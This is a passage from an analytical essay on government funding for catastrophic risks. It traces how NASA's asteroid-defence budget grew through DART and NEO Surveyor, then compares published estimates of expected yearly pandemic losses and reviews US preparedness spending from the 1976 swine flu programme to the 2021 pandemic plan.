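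| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | Plan to bring an asteroid to the Moon |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress pays for work on a deflection test |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA formally proposes the deflection test |

The budget request for 2011 followed a change in plans for human spaceflight. In 2009 a review committee concluded that Constellation, the programme to return people to the Moon, was unsustainable, and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one alternative destination. The White House then cancelled Constellation and asked for five times as much money to observe near-Earth objects. NASA explained that some of these asteroids "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010 a new national space policy set a target of sending people to an asteroid by 2025.

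In its 2014 budget request, NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. The agency needed to find a suitable asteroid, so it asked to double the observation budget to $40 million. Dreier thinks it unlikely that the large meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 prompted the increase, because the White House had settled on the figure before the explosion.

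The jump in funding in 2019 paid mainly for DART, the deflection test. Congress had begun to fund DART in 2017, two years before NASA formally asked for it. The mission belonged to the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow. Dreier infers that members of Congress wanted to keep the laboratory busy. DART was also cheap and quick, and it carried new technology from several NASA centres, which gave them a reason to support it.

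An increase in DART's funding did not always mean more money for searching. In 2018 DART's funding rose from $16.1 million to $41 million, while spending on observations fell from $43.9 million to $35 million. Observation spending rose to $59 million the next year.

In 2023 NASA spent $137.8 million on planetary defence, its term for finding dangerous asteroids and preparing to deflect them. That was about 42 times the $3.3 million it spent in 2008. A slide presentation of Dreier's analysis, The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, summarises the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". In other words, frightening events led Congress to pass mandates, but budgets grew when asteroid work helped with something else that NASA or a member of Congress already wanted.

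### Why NEO Surveyor kept losing

NEO Surveyor should find most of the remaining 140-metre asteroids. It observes in infrared light, so it can detect dark asteroids that reflect too little sunlight for most telescopes on the ground. Its supporters spent more than 15 years trying to get it built.

For most of that time the telescope, then called NEOCam, had to compete in NASA's Discovery programme, which selects planetary science missions costing roughly $500 million to $1 billion. The team applied several times, reached the final round and received money for further study, but never won. The judges compared missions by their scientific value, so a benefit-cost ratio of any size would have made no difference. A telescope that counts asteroids produces some good science, but most of its value lies in protecting people, and the competition gave little credit for that.

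NASA removed the obstacle in fiscal year 2018 by moving planetary defence out of a research budget and giving it its own budget line, alongside Mars exploration and the Discovery programme. DART was the first spacecraft funded from it, and in 2019 NASA announced that it intended the asteroid telescope to be the second.

Even then, the money came slowly. NASA formally committed to building NEO Surveyor in late 2022. By then the expected cost had doubled from a high estimate of $600 million to $1.2 billion, and the launch had slipped from 2026 to June 2028, Gizmodo reported. Congress added $50 million for 2023, but the head of NASA's planetary science division said this was not enough to restore the earlier date, according to SpaceNews.

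The higher cost also weakens the benefit-cost case. Palley and colleagues based their threshold of $3 million per life on a telescope cost of $800 million. At $1.2 billion, the threshold would rise to roughly $4.5 million, which is still far below the American figure but above the worldwide one.

### How well the explanation holds up

Dreier's explanation rests on three large increases at a single agency, NASA, their timing, and the reasons NASA gave for them. Those reasons are weaker evidence than they look, because an agency writes a budget request to win support and will mention whatever the White House and Congress currently care about, whether or not that is why it wants the money.

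The National Research Council report is the main rival explanation for the 2011 request. It appeared in early 2010, just before the request, and NASA cited it there together with the plans for astronauts, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. The White House asked for $20.8 million, which was too little to reach the goal. If it had mainly wanted to follow the report and obey the 2005 law, it would have had reason to ask for $50 million. The smaller request is only weak evidence that the report wasn't the main motive, because governments often fund part of what a committee describes.

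The 2014 request supports Dreier's explanation better, since there was a new astronaut mission and no new report of comparable weight. But NASA gave up the Asteroid Redirect Mission in 2017, and after the dip in 2018 the observation budget reached a record high. Plans for astronauts may therefore explain when the budget rose, but not why it stayed up. Once NASA had staff, telescopes and contracts in place, the programme could presumably keep its funding without the original reason.

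The report and the astronaut plans most likely both contributed. The report gave NASA a respectable plan with cost estimates, and the change in human spaceflight gave the White House a reason to pay for part of it that year. Dreier also credits the report with helping lay the foundations for the increase.

NASA's second benefit-cost study came out in 2017, shortly before the agency asked for $150 million, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the funding. The study called for a space telescope to search for asteroids, so one would expect the telescope to have come first if the study had been the main reason. Instead, $98 million of the $157 million for 2019 went to DART.

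Two of Dreier's broader claims need qualifying. The claim that growth came mostly at NASA's request fits the years up to 2016, but Congress gave $10 million more than NASA asked for in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018, and it topped up NEO Surveyor's funding in 2023. The claim that outside events did little for budgets is true only of the budget that followed each event. NEO Surveyor exists in its present form because of the goal Congress set in 2005, so the alarms of the 1990s and 2000s may have influenced spending fifteen or more years later.

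The pattern may also be specific to NASA. The agency focuses on exploration and science, and asteroid defence had to compete with projects that had more supporters. An agency focused on protecting people from disasters might respond more directly to evidence about risk.

Some advocates now want the military to take over planetary defence. Leonard David, in *NASA or the Space Force*, quotes one of them, Peter Garretson of the American Foreign Policy Council, who describes the move as a natural extension of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The Space Force has a much bigger budget. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut who has worked on asteroid defence for years, objects that people in other countries would not trust warnings from any nation's military. Public trust would matter a good deal because a deflection might have to begin when the chance of impact was still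 only one in five or one in twenty. The proposal would follow the strategy Dreier describes, in which one programme borrows another's purpose, but Schweickart's objection shows that this can have drawbacks.

### The 2024 YR4 scare

A new test of Dreier's explanation came in early 2025. Astronomers had found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, between 40 and 90 metres across, with a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. Such chances usually fall to zero within days as observations improve, but this one rose, reaching 3.1% on 18 February before further observations ruled out an impact. According to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025), the asteroid was the first for which NASA used its formal procedure for notifying other agencies and international partners, which applies once the chance of impact exceeds 1%.

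The scare attracted plenty of political interest. Jared Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded", and members of both parties supported the work at a House subcommittee hearing in May. Public support was already broad. In a Pew Research Center poll from July 2023, 60% of respondents thought monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon and 11% for Mars. NASA's budget has never closely matched those priorities, and in 2024 planetary defence received less than 1% of it.

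That same month the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget for 2026 by 47%. It still requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million. The House had proposed only the amount the White House requested, but Congress adopted the Senate's higher figure. The president signed the bill on 23 January 2026.

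The evidence suggests that the NEO Surveyor telescope kept its funding because NASA had already committed to it and it was close to launch, rather than because of the asteroid scare. When NASA committed to the mission in 2022, Dreier (2022) noted in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed* that the agency very rarely cancels a project after that stage. The White House's request for 2027 would cut NASA's science budget by 46%, but it again keeps NEO Surveyor. It also keeps the Roman Space Telescope and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, neither of which is for asteroid defence. Dreier (2026) observes in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that all three are close to launch.

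OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already on its way to study Apophis, supports the same conclusion. The White House has proposed cancelling it two years running, but Congress gave it $20 million for 2026. Dani Mendoza DellaGiustina, who leads the mission from the University of Arizona, believes that its use for planetary defence helped to save it. Lobbying by the university and support from an Arizona congressman and senator also helped, much as local interests had helped DART.

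Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and another $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate's proposal of 12 November would give NASA's science programmes $7.43 billion, nearly twice the $3.9 billion the White House proposed, according to Smith (2026) in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December.

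### What the money has bought so far

By January 2019 astronomers had found about 40% of the estimated near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres. By May 2025, five years after the deadline in the 2005 act, the figure was 44%, according to the chairman of the House Science Committee. At that pace, reaching 90% would take roughly another seventy years, although estimates of the total keep changing and the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

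Detection has improved less than the more than fortyfold growth in the budget might suggest, because most of the growth paid for DART, which does not find asteroids, and for NEO Surveyor, a telescope that has not yet launched. The 2026 request left only about $38 million for the rest of planetary defence, slightly less than NASA spent on observations in 2014, even before adjusting for inflation.

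The pace should increase soon. The NEO Surveyor telescope could launch as early as September 2027, and NASA (2026) reported in October that its sunshade, the largest part of the spacecraft, was ready. The director of the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, told the House hearing that NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory in Chile would together provide ten times as much data as all other current sources combined.

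NASA's planetary defence budget is likely to shrink in 2028. In its 2026 plans, the agency expected to spend $346.3 million in 2027 but only $81 million in 2028, once it had paid for most of NEO Surveyor. No comparable spacecraft is set to replace NEO Surveyor in the budget, although NASA has received proposals for one, including a mission that could inspect a newly discovered asteroid at short notice.

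Apophis offers an obvious occasion for new spending. On 13 April 2029 it will pass closer to Earth than geostationary satellites, with no risk of impact, and scientists want spacecraft there beforehand to see how Earth's gravity changes it. OSIRIS-APEX will not arrive until about two months after the flyby. The United States has two small spacecraft in storage that could perhaps go earlier, but NASA's science chief, Nicky Fox, said in 2025 that the agency had found no workable plan for an earlier visit without significant money it did not have. By May 2025 the European Space Agency had provided initial funding for RAMSES, a mission designed to reach Apophis before the flyby, and had scheduled the decision on full funding for its ministerial conference that November.

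## Pandemics: estimates of the expected yearly loss

Influenza pandemics have broken out several times a century since at least 1700, so analysts can start from a record of deaths, which they don't have for large asteroid impacts. The record is difficult to use because the 1918 pandemic killed several times as many people as all the others in it combined.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) estimated in *Pandemic risk* that influenza pandemics cause an expected loss of about 720,000 lives and $500 billion a year, the latter equal to 0.6% of world income. Their earlier and longer paper, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), contains most of the calculations.

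### From past pandemics to expected deaths

Fan and colleagues measure a pandemic's severity in deaths per 10,000 people. At the world's 2015 population, one death per 10,000 is 735,000 deaths. They could establish substantial death tolls for seven influenza pandemics since 1700. Six of them killed 3 to 8 people per 10,000. The pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed 20 to 50 million people, or 110 to 270 per 10,000.

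The estimate for pandemics that kill fewer than 10 in every 10,000 people is based on recent history. It assumes two such pandemics per century, killing an average of 2.5 in every 10,000 people worldwide, which comes to about 37,000 expected deaths a year.

A single event is not enough to fit a curve for the larger pandemics, so here they used published results from AIR Worldwide, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers. They fitted an exceedance probability function to AIR's figures for the United States:

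r(s) = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3)

Here s is the number of American deaths per 10,000 people and r(s) is the chance per year of a pandemic at least that severe. The exponent makes the tail very fat, so at high severities, doubling the death toll only cuts the probability to about 40% of what it was. The table compares this curve with a thinner-tailed exponential curve fitted to the same expected severity.

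| US deaths per 10,000 | Deaths worldwide | Return time, fat-tailed curve | Return time, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 7 million | 63 years | 10 years |
| 8.8 (a modern repeat of 1918) | 21 to 33 million | 175 years | 150 years |
| 30 | Perhaps 100 million | 875 years | 27 million years |

The two curves give nearly the same likelihood for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, but their likelihoods for a pandemic three or four times as deadly differ by a factor of about 30,000. Fan and colleagues chose the fat-tailed curve because AIR estimates that the largest event occurs once in 1,000 years.

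Large pandemics, those with a severity above 4, are expected to kill about 0.18 Americans per 10,000 each year, which is the area under the curve beyond that severity. In AIR's model, death rates are four to ten times higher in poorer countries than in rich ones. Applying those ratios raises the worldwide average to 0.93 per 10,000, or 680,000 deaths a year. Including smaller pandemics brings the total to 720,000. Fan and colleagues judged that the true figure could be 40% higher or lower.

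Their formula implies a higher number. The area beyond 4 counts only the part of each pandemic's severity above that threshold, so it omits the first four deaths per 10,000 in every large pandemic. Including them adds 4 × r(4), or about 0.06, which would raise the worldwide total to roughly 950,000 deaths, still within the 40% margin.

### Valuing the deaths

Fan and colleagues then estimated what share of a year's income people would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. They took 1.6% for high-income countries from the literature and assumed lower shares for poorer ones. They also adjusted for age, giving more weight to deaths of people with more years left to live. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in the table follows from their figures for a 35-year-old.

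| Countries by income | Expected deaths per year | Implied VSL | Yearly value of deaths, $ billion | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120,000 | $55,000 | 7 | 1.1% |
| Lower-middle | 390,000 | $230,000 | 100 | 1.6% |
| Upper-middle | 180,000 | $1.1 million | 200 | 1.0% |
| High | 28,000 | $6.6 million | 180 | 0.3% |
| World | 720,000 | | 490 | 0.6% |

High-income countries have 4% of the expected deaths but 37% of the dollar loss. The worldwide total therefore mostly reflects what richer people would pay, even though the loss is largest relative to income in lower-middle-income countries. NASA's 2003 asteroid team valued every life at $1.6 million. Doing the same here would more than double the expected loss, to about $1.15 trillion a year.

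### Why counting only lost income gives a much smaller figure

In the 2016 paper, Fan and colleagues counted lost income separately, assuming that a smaller pandemic would cost 1% of a year's world income and a severe one 4%. Multiplying these losses by the yearly chance of each gave about $80 billion a year, which brought the total, including deaths, to $570 billion, or 0.7% of world income. (Their figure for severe pandemics matches a loss of 5%. At 4%, the total for lost income would be about $67 billion.) They describe the $500 billion in the 2018 article as including lost income too, but it is close to the 2016 figure for deaths alone.

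Most earlier studies counted only lost income, so they would have captured about a seventh of this total. People value their lives at far more than they earn in a year. For example, someone who pays 1% of a year's income to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has an implied value of a statistical life (VSL) of 100 years' income. Lost income includes only what people fail to produce because they have died, are sick or are afraid of infection. The World Bank estimated that a pandemic as severe as 1918 would reduce world output by about 5%, with about 60% of that drop caused by people's efforts to avoid infection. In the 2016 calculation, the deaths in an average severe pandemic are worth about 36% of a year's world income.

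Lost income matters more in smaller pandemics, where it makes up about 40% of the total. But smaller pandemics contribute little to the expected loss, about 95% of which comes from pandemics that kill more than 7 million people. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches nearly the same result. It measures epidemic deaths as a share of population and attributes 94% of them to years in which epidemics killed at least one person in 1,000.

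The Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future, hosted by the US National Academy of Medicine, proposed about $4.5 billion a year in extra spending on preparedness. Its 2016 report, *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security*, put the expected loss from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year, counting economic losses but not the value of lives lost. At $60 billion, the spending would have to prevent 7.5% of the expected loss to cover its cost. At Fan and colleagues' estimate of $570 billion, which includes deaths, it would have to prevent only 0.8%. Including deaths lowers the required reduction nearly tenfold but adds no evidence that the spending works.

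### How often a pandemic like Covid-19 occurs

Influenza is only one cause of pandemics. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled a record of 476 epidemics of many diseases since 1600. They measured intensity as deaths per 1,000 people in the world per year. They studied how intensity varies using only the 395 epidemics up to 1945, because vaccines and new treatments ended many later ones. Only 182 of these 395 had both a known duration and a known death toll.

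The distribution of epidemic intensity stayed much the same over the centuries, but the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold. Marani and colleagues therefore took the distribution from the long record and the frequency from the most recent 20 years. They estimated that a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 now occurs once in 400 years on average, compared with once in 91 years around 1918. Their estimate for a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 was once in 59 years. They warned that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the 400-year interval to 127 years.

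The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used the corrected version, which makes a pandemic like Covid-19 a once-in-105-years event. Anyone can check this from their formula. About 38% of epidemics are large enough to count, 7.2% of those reach the intensity of Covid-19, and seven of the 20 most recent years had a new epidemic:

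0.38 × 0.072 × 7/20 = 0.0096 per year

By the same formula, a pandemic as intense as 1918 occurs only about once in 800 years.

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) used computer simulations of the spread of disease and estimated a much higher frequency. They put the yearly chance of an event as deadly as Covid-19 at 2% to 3%, and they expect respiratory epidemics to kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. The Center for Global Development, the research institute that published the work, concedes that this average may seem too high, since far fewer people would die in a typical year.

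| Estimate | Diseases covered | Average time between pandemics like Covid-19 | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza | | 720,000 |
| Marani and colleagues, before correction | All in the historical record | 59 years | |
| Glennerster and colleagues | All in the historical record | 105 years | About 240,000 |
| Madhav and colleagues | Mainly respiratory | 33 to 50 years | 2.5 million |

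The estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of ten. Some of the gap comes from the diseases each team covered, but that cannot be the main reason, because the lowest figure covers the widest range. A more recent chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, presents the approaches without choosing among them.

### The $712 billion estimate

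Glennerster and colleagues estimated the expected loss from all pandemics at $712 billion a year, of which deaths account for 73%, lost output for 16% and lost schooling for 11%. They had estimated $800 billion a year in a November 2022 presentation, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*.

They valued each death at $1.3 million worldwide. To estimate lost output, they fitted a line to five epidemics (the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid-19). On that line, doubling the death rate raises the economic loss by about 38%. They assumed that the ratio of lost schooling to lost output is always the same as it was in Covid-19.

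Their total of $712 billion is larger than Fan and colleagues' $500 billion, but it is based on a third as many deaths. It is an average over all future years, in which growing incomes make each loss bigger. They calculated it by multiplying the expected loss in 2021 by r ÷ (r − y), where r is a discount rate of 4% and y is income growth of 1.6%. That factor is 1.67, so the expected loss in 2021 was about $427 billion. Deaths made up $311 billion of that, or about 240,000 deaths at $1.3 million each.

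The discount rate matters more for pandemics than for asteroids. A rate of 2% raises the multiplier to 5 and the yearly loss to $2.1 trillion, assuming the same number and severity of pandemics.

The total also depends on the most severe pandemic the analyst includes. In the curve from Marani and colleagues, a pandemic twice as intense is only about 40% less likely. Probability falls so slowly that the expected loss would be infinite if the size of the world's population didn't limit the number of deaths. Glennerster and colleagues didn't trust the curve at such extremes, so they assumed that no pandemic would be worse than the highest credible estimate for 1918, which is 100 million deaths, or 17.8 per 1,000 people per year.

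| Worst pandemic allowed | Expected loss, $ billion per year |
|---|---|
| Half as intense as the high estimate for 1918 | 494 |
| As intense as the high estimate for 1918 | 712 |
| Twice as intense | 836 |
| No limit short of human extinction | 1,486 |

They call their limit conservative, and it does lower the total. But extending the formula without a limit is hardly credible. It gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 31,000 that a pandemic kills everybody, and nothing in four centuries of epidemics could confirm or refute that number.

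### How much depends on 1918

The 1918 pandemic strongly influences any estimate from the historical record. The next table shows a simple average over 300 years for the seven influenza pandemics that Fan and colleagues list, scaled to the 2015 population.

| Treatment of the 1918 pandemic | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Left out | 87,000 |
| 21 to 33 million deaths, AIR's estimate for a repeat today | 160,000 to 200,000 |
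| The death rate of 1918, if it killed 20 million | 360,000 |
| The death rate of 1918, if it killed 50 million | 750,000 |

The average therefore doubles if we use historians' high estimate of the 1918 death toll instead of their low one, and falls by three quarters or more if we leave that pandemic out. The 1918 pandemic may have been exceptional, partly because of the world war, but there is also reason to doubt the low counts. As Fan and colleagues point out, about 14 million people died in India alone. If only 20 million had died worldwide, India would have had about 70% of the deaths with 18% of the world's population.

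Fan and colleagues' estimate of 720,000 expected deaths a year is far above the 160,000 to 200,000 that a modern repeat of 1918 would give. Their estimate is higher because AIR's model includes pandemics worse than 1918, which nobody has observed. It therefore depends more on a commercial model, to which they had only partial access, than on the historical record.

### Engineered pathogens

None of these curves includes pathogens that someone has deliberately made more dangerous. Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates of that risk, including forecasts on Metaculus that imply a 7.6% chance that an engineered pathogen will reduce the world's population by at least 10% over a period of five years or less before 2100. Spread over about 75 years, that is 0.1% a year. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the forecasts imply at least 800,000 expected deaths a year, more than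 Fan and colleagues' figure for all influenza pandemics.

In a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, which implies about 1.1 million expected deaths a year. People who attend such a conference probably worry about these risks more than most, and forecasters on Metaculus have no past cases to test their judgement against. The estimates are good enough to show that leaving out engineered pathogens could halve the estimated loss, but not to give a precise total.

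### The argument from Covid-19

Shulman and Thornley also offer an argument that avoids unprecedented events. They cite an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is then worth

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

The $16 trillion estimate dates from October 2020 and assumes 625,000 American deaths. Confirmed deaths have since passed 1.2 million, so the true cost may be higher. Shulman and Thornley put the yearly risk at about 1%, so a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would cut it by a fifth. They consider such a reduction easily achievable.

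The margin is small, though. Their list of measures consists mainly of the Biden administration's 2023 plan for biological threats, at $88.2 billion over five years, and a national system for detecting new pathogens in water and wastewater. That system would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Over a decade the whole list costs about $30 billion a year, so it has to remove nearly a fifth of the risk to break even. If Madhav and colleagues are right that the yearly chance is 2% to 3%, removing 6% to 9% of the risk is enough.

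The calculation leaves out benefits to other countries and protection against worse pandemics, both of which would strengthen the case. Its weak point is that Shulman and Thornley base the figure of 0.2 percentage points on judgement rather than a model. The Effective Altruism Forum essay found that epidemics have tended to kill a smaller share of humanity over time, but antibiotics and better hospitals could explain this decline, rather than any special preparation for pandemics.

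### From an expected loss to a programme that reduces it

Fan and colleagues did not estimate how much of the loss a programme would prevent. Glennerster and colleagues estimated this for one measure, building vaccine factories before a pandemic starts.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, it took about two years from the detection of the virus to produce enough vaccine for 70% of humanity, and most of the delay came from expanding production after approval. Glennerster and colleagues propose spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on enough spare capacity to cut the two years to six months. They compare this with rushing to build factories only once the pandemic has begun. The amounts are present values in billions of dollars, up to the end of the next major pandemic.

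| | Build in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Costs, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefits | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The estimated expected loss from the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid-19 is $8.4 trillion. The programme's extra benefit of $539 billion is about 6% of that. Vaccines come too late to prevent the early deaths, might fail, and in the central case can prevent at most half of the harm. The programme's high return therefore doesn't depend on very optimistic assumptions about how much of the risk it removes.

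One questionable assumption is that ordinary vaccine makers would rent the idle factories and cover 70% of the yearly cost. Glennerster and colleagues report that companies were closing vaccine plants after Covid-19 for lack of demand. Without any rent, the programme would cost about $100 billion more by their formula, which still leaves a net gain of around $400 billion. Reserve factories may also fail when needed. During Covid-19, the American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep capacity ready, but contamination at its plant prevented it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as planned.

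The programme would still be better than waiting unless major pandemics were 20 times rarer than estimated, or vaccines could prevent only 3% of the harm instead of half. These tests change one assumption at a time, so a combination of smaller errors could still make waiting the better choice. Even so, the tests make this case much better supported than the figure of 0.2 percentage points, because readers can see which steps produce the benefit and replace any number they doubt.

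Returns diminish as the programme grows. Half the capacity costs $30 billion up front and yields a net gain of $303 billion. Spending another $30 billion adds $201 billion to the net gain, and a further $53 billion adds about the same amount.

Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by building capacity for its own population even if no other country did so. For Brazil the gain would be $15 billion, or $70 per person. These gains give both countries a reason to build factories themselves, although they might hope to benefit from factories that others pay for.

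## Pandemics: how preparedness has been funded and cut

Pandemics have received far more public money than asteroids, but in bursts. In the United States, most of the large sums since 1976 followed an outbreak or an attack, and officials justified them by citing the immediate danger. Most published estimates of expected yearly loss date from 2016 or later, so they cannot explain the earlier budgets.

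### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 a swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. On 13 March David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole population for $134 million.

President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for swine flu vaccine on 24 March 1976. The House approved it by 354 votes to 12 and the Senate by 61 to 7, and Ford signed the bill on 15 April. These dates come from *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), by two Harvard scholars whom a later health secretary asked to study the affair. Congress hurried partly because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production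 for months.

Sencer gave no probability of a pandemic in his memo, but argued that "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Neustadt and Fineberg describe officials who were proud of refusing to give the president a number in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. One scientist explained the logic to them with a four-cell table showing each combination of programme or no programme and pandemic or no pandemic. Only a pandemic without a programme did avoidable harm to public health, so the answer was always to vaccinate. Some of the scientists did estimate probabilities that year, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper.

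A benefit-cost analysis would probably have supported the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) put its direct cost at $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. At EPA's value of a statistical life of $7.4 million, saving 68 lives would justify that cost. If a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths, a pandemic probability of about 1 in 370 was enough for the program to be worth its cost.

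But that calculation compares the programme only with doing nothing, and a third option was to make the vaccine and store it. Only the decision to manufacture had to be made within two weeks. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have separated it from the decision to vaccinate, and tied vaccination to a trigger such as a second outbreak. Sencer feared that if they waited, the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Stockpiling would have given less protection in a pandemic but avoided side effects if none came, so choosing between the two plans requires an estimate of how likely a pandemic was.

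The pandemic never came, and the programme was in trouble well before that was clear. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not release vaccine until the government took over liability for side effects. Newspapers reported the cost as $1.9 billion, which included $1.8 billion for jobs that the Senate had added to the same bill. Vaccination began in October and reached 45 million people. It stopped on 16 December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later research confirmed the link, at roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

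*Discover* magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* blames the episode for a lasting backlash against flu vaccination. Its effect on budgets is harder to establish. Iskander, Strikas and colleagues (2013), in *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, show that it led to the first American pandemic plan, in 1978. The CDC also started buying seasonal flu vaccine for people at high risk. It planned to buy 8 to 9 million doses but bought 3.4 million in the first season and 2.4 million in the second, and the purchases ended after 1980. Iskander and colleagues attribute this to tight budgets and do not mention lost credibility. In 1995, fewer than 60% of state health departments saw a need for their own pandemic plan.

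### Anthrax and avian flu

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield, a programme to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Congress set aside $5.6 billion for it.

BioShield was designed to assure companies that they would have a buyer. A company that develops a treatment for anthrax has almost no customer except the government, and it cannot be sure that the government will still want the product eight years later. Congress therefore put the whole sum into a reserve that could be spent over ten years. For a purchase to qualify, the Department of Homeland Security first had to find that the agent the product targeted was a material threat to the country. The department had to judge whether an enemy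 could do serious harm with the agent, but it did not have to consider the yearly chance of an attack.

The guarantee did not ensure that companies would deliver working products. The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to a small company called VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine, but the government cancelled the contract in 2006 after VaxGen missed its deadlines.

Avian influenza prompted the next large increase in funding. The H5N1 strain had killed six of the 18 people known to have caught it in Hong Kong in 1997, and it reappeared in 2003 and spread through Asian poultry. About 60% of the people with confirmed infections died. In November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, mostly for new ways of making vaccine and for stockpiles of vaccines and antiviral drugs. Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June. The December law also protected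 manufacturers from most lawsuits over products used in a pandemic. A dispute over liability had delayed the vaccine in 1976.

The health department's 2005 pandemic plan gave two scenarios, with about 209,000 American deaths in a moderate pandemic and 1.9 million in a severe one. It did not include the probability of either, which is needed to calculate an expected loss. Congress apparently considered the death estimates sufficient, and granted 86% of the funding request.

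This money lasted longer than most. According to Iskander and colleagues, state health departments received $550 million, and the government bought enough antiviral drugs to treat a quarter of the population. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop and produce medicines for health emergencies. By 2008, 89% of the local health departments that answered a survey had written or updated a pandemic flu plan in the previous year. An agency with contracts and suppliers is harder to abolish than a yearly purchase of vaccine. NASA's asteroid budget similarly stayed up once it paid for staff and telescopes.

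### Ebola, Covid-19 and the $65 billion plan

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa produced the same quick response. President Obama asked for $6.2 billion in November 2014, and Congress approved $5.4 billion in December. Most of it paid for the emergency, but some went to laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries. When the Zika virus spread through the Americas in 2016, Congress took more than seven months to approve new money. Meanwhile, the White House moved $510 million in Ebola funds, which had been meant to prevent future epidemics, to the Zika response.

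In September 2021, when Covid-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House published *American Pandemic Preparedness*. The plan would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Its largest item was $24.2 billion for vaccines, to have one ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat.

Unlike the earlier requests, this one came with an expected loss. It took the estimate that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion and supposed that such a pandemic happens every 20 years:

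$16 trillion ÷ 20 = $800 billion a year

At a rate of once in 20 years, the plan had to remove only about 1% of the risk to cover its cost. The published estimates are all lower, ranging from once in 33 years to once in 105. At the lowest rate, the expected loss is about $150 billion a year, and the plan would have to remove 4% to 6% of it to cover its cost. That weakens the case for the plan but is hardly a reason to refuse to fund it.

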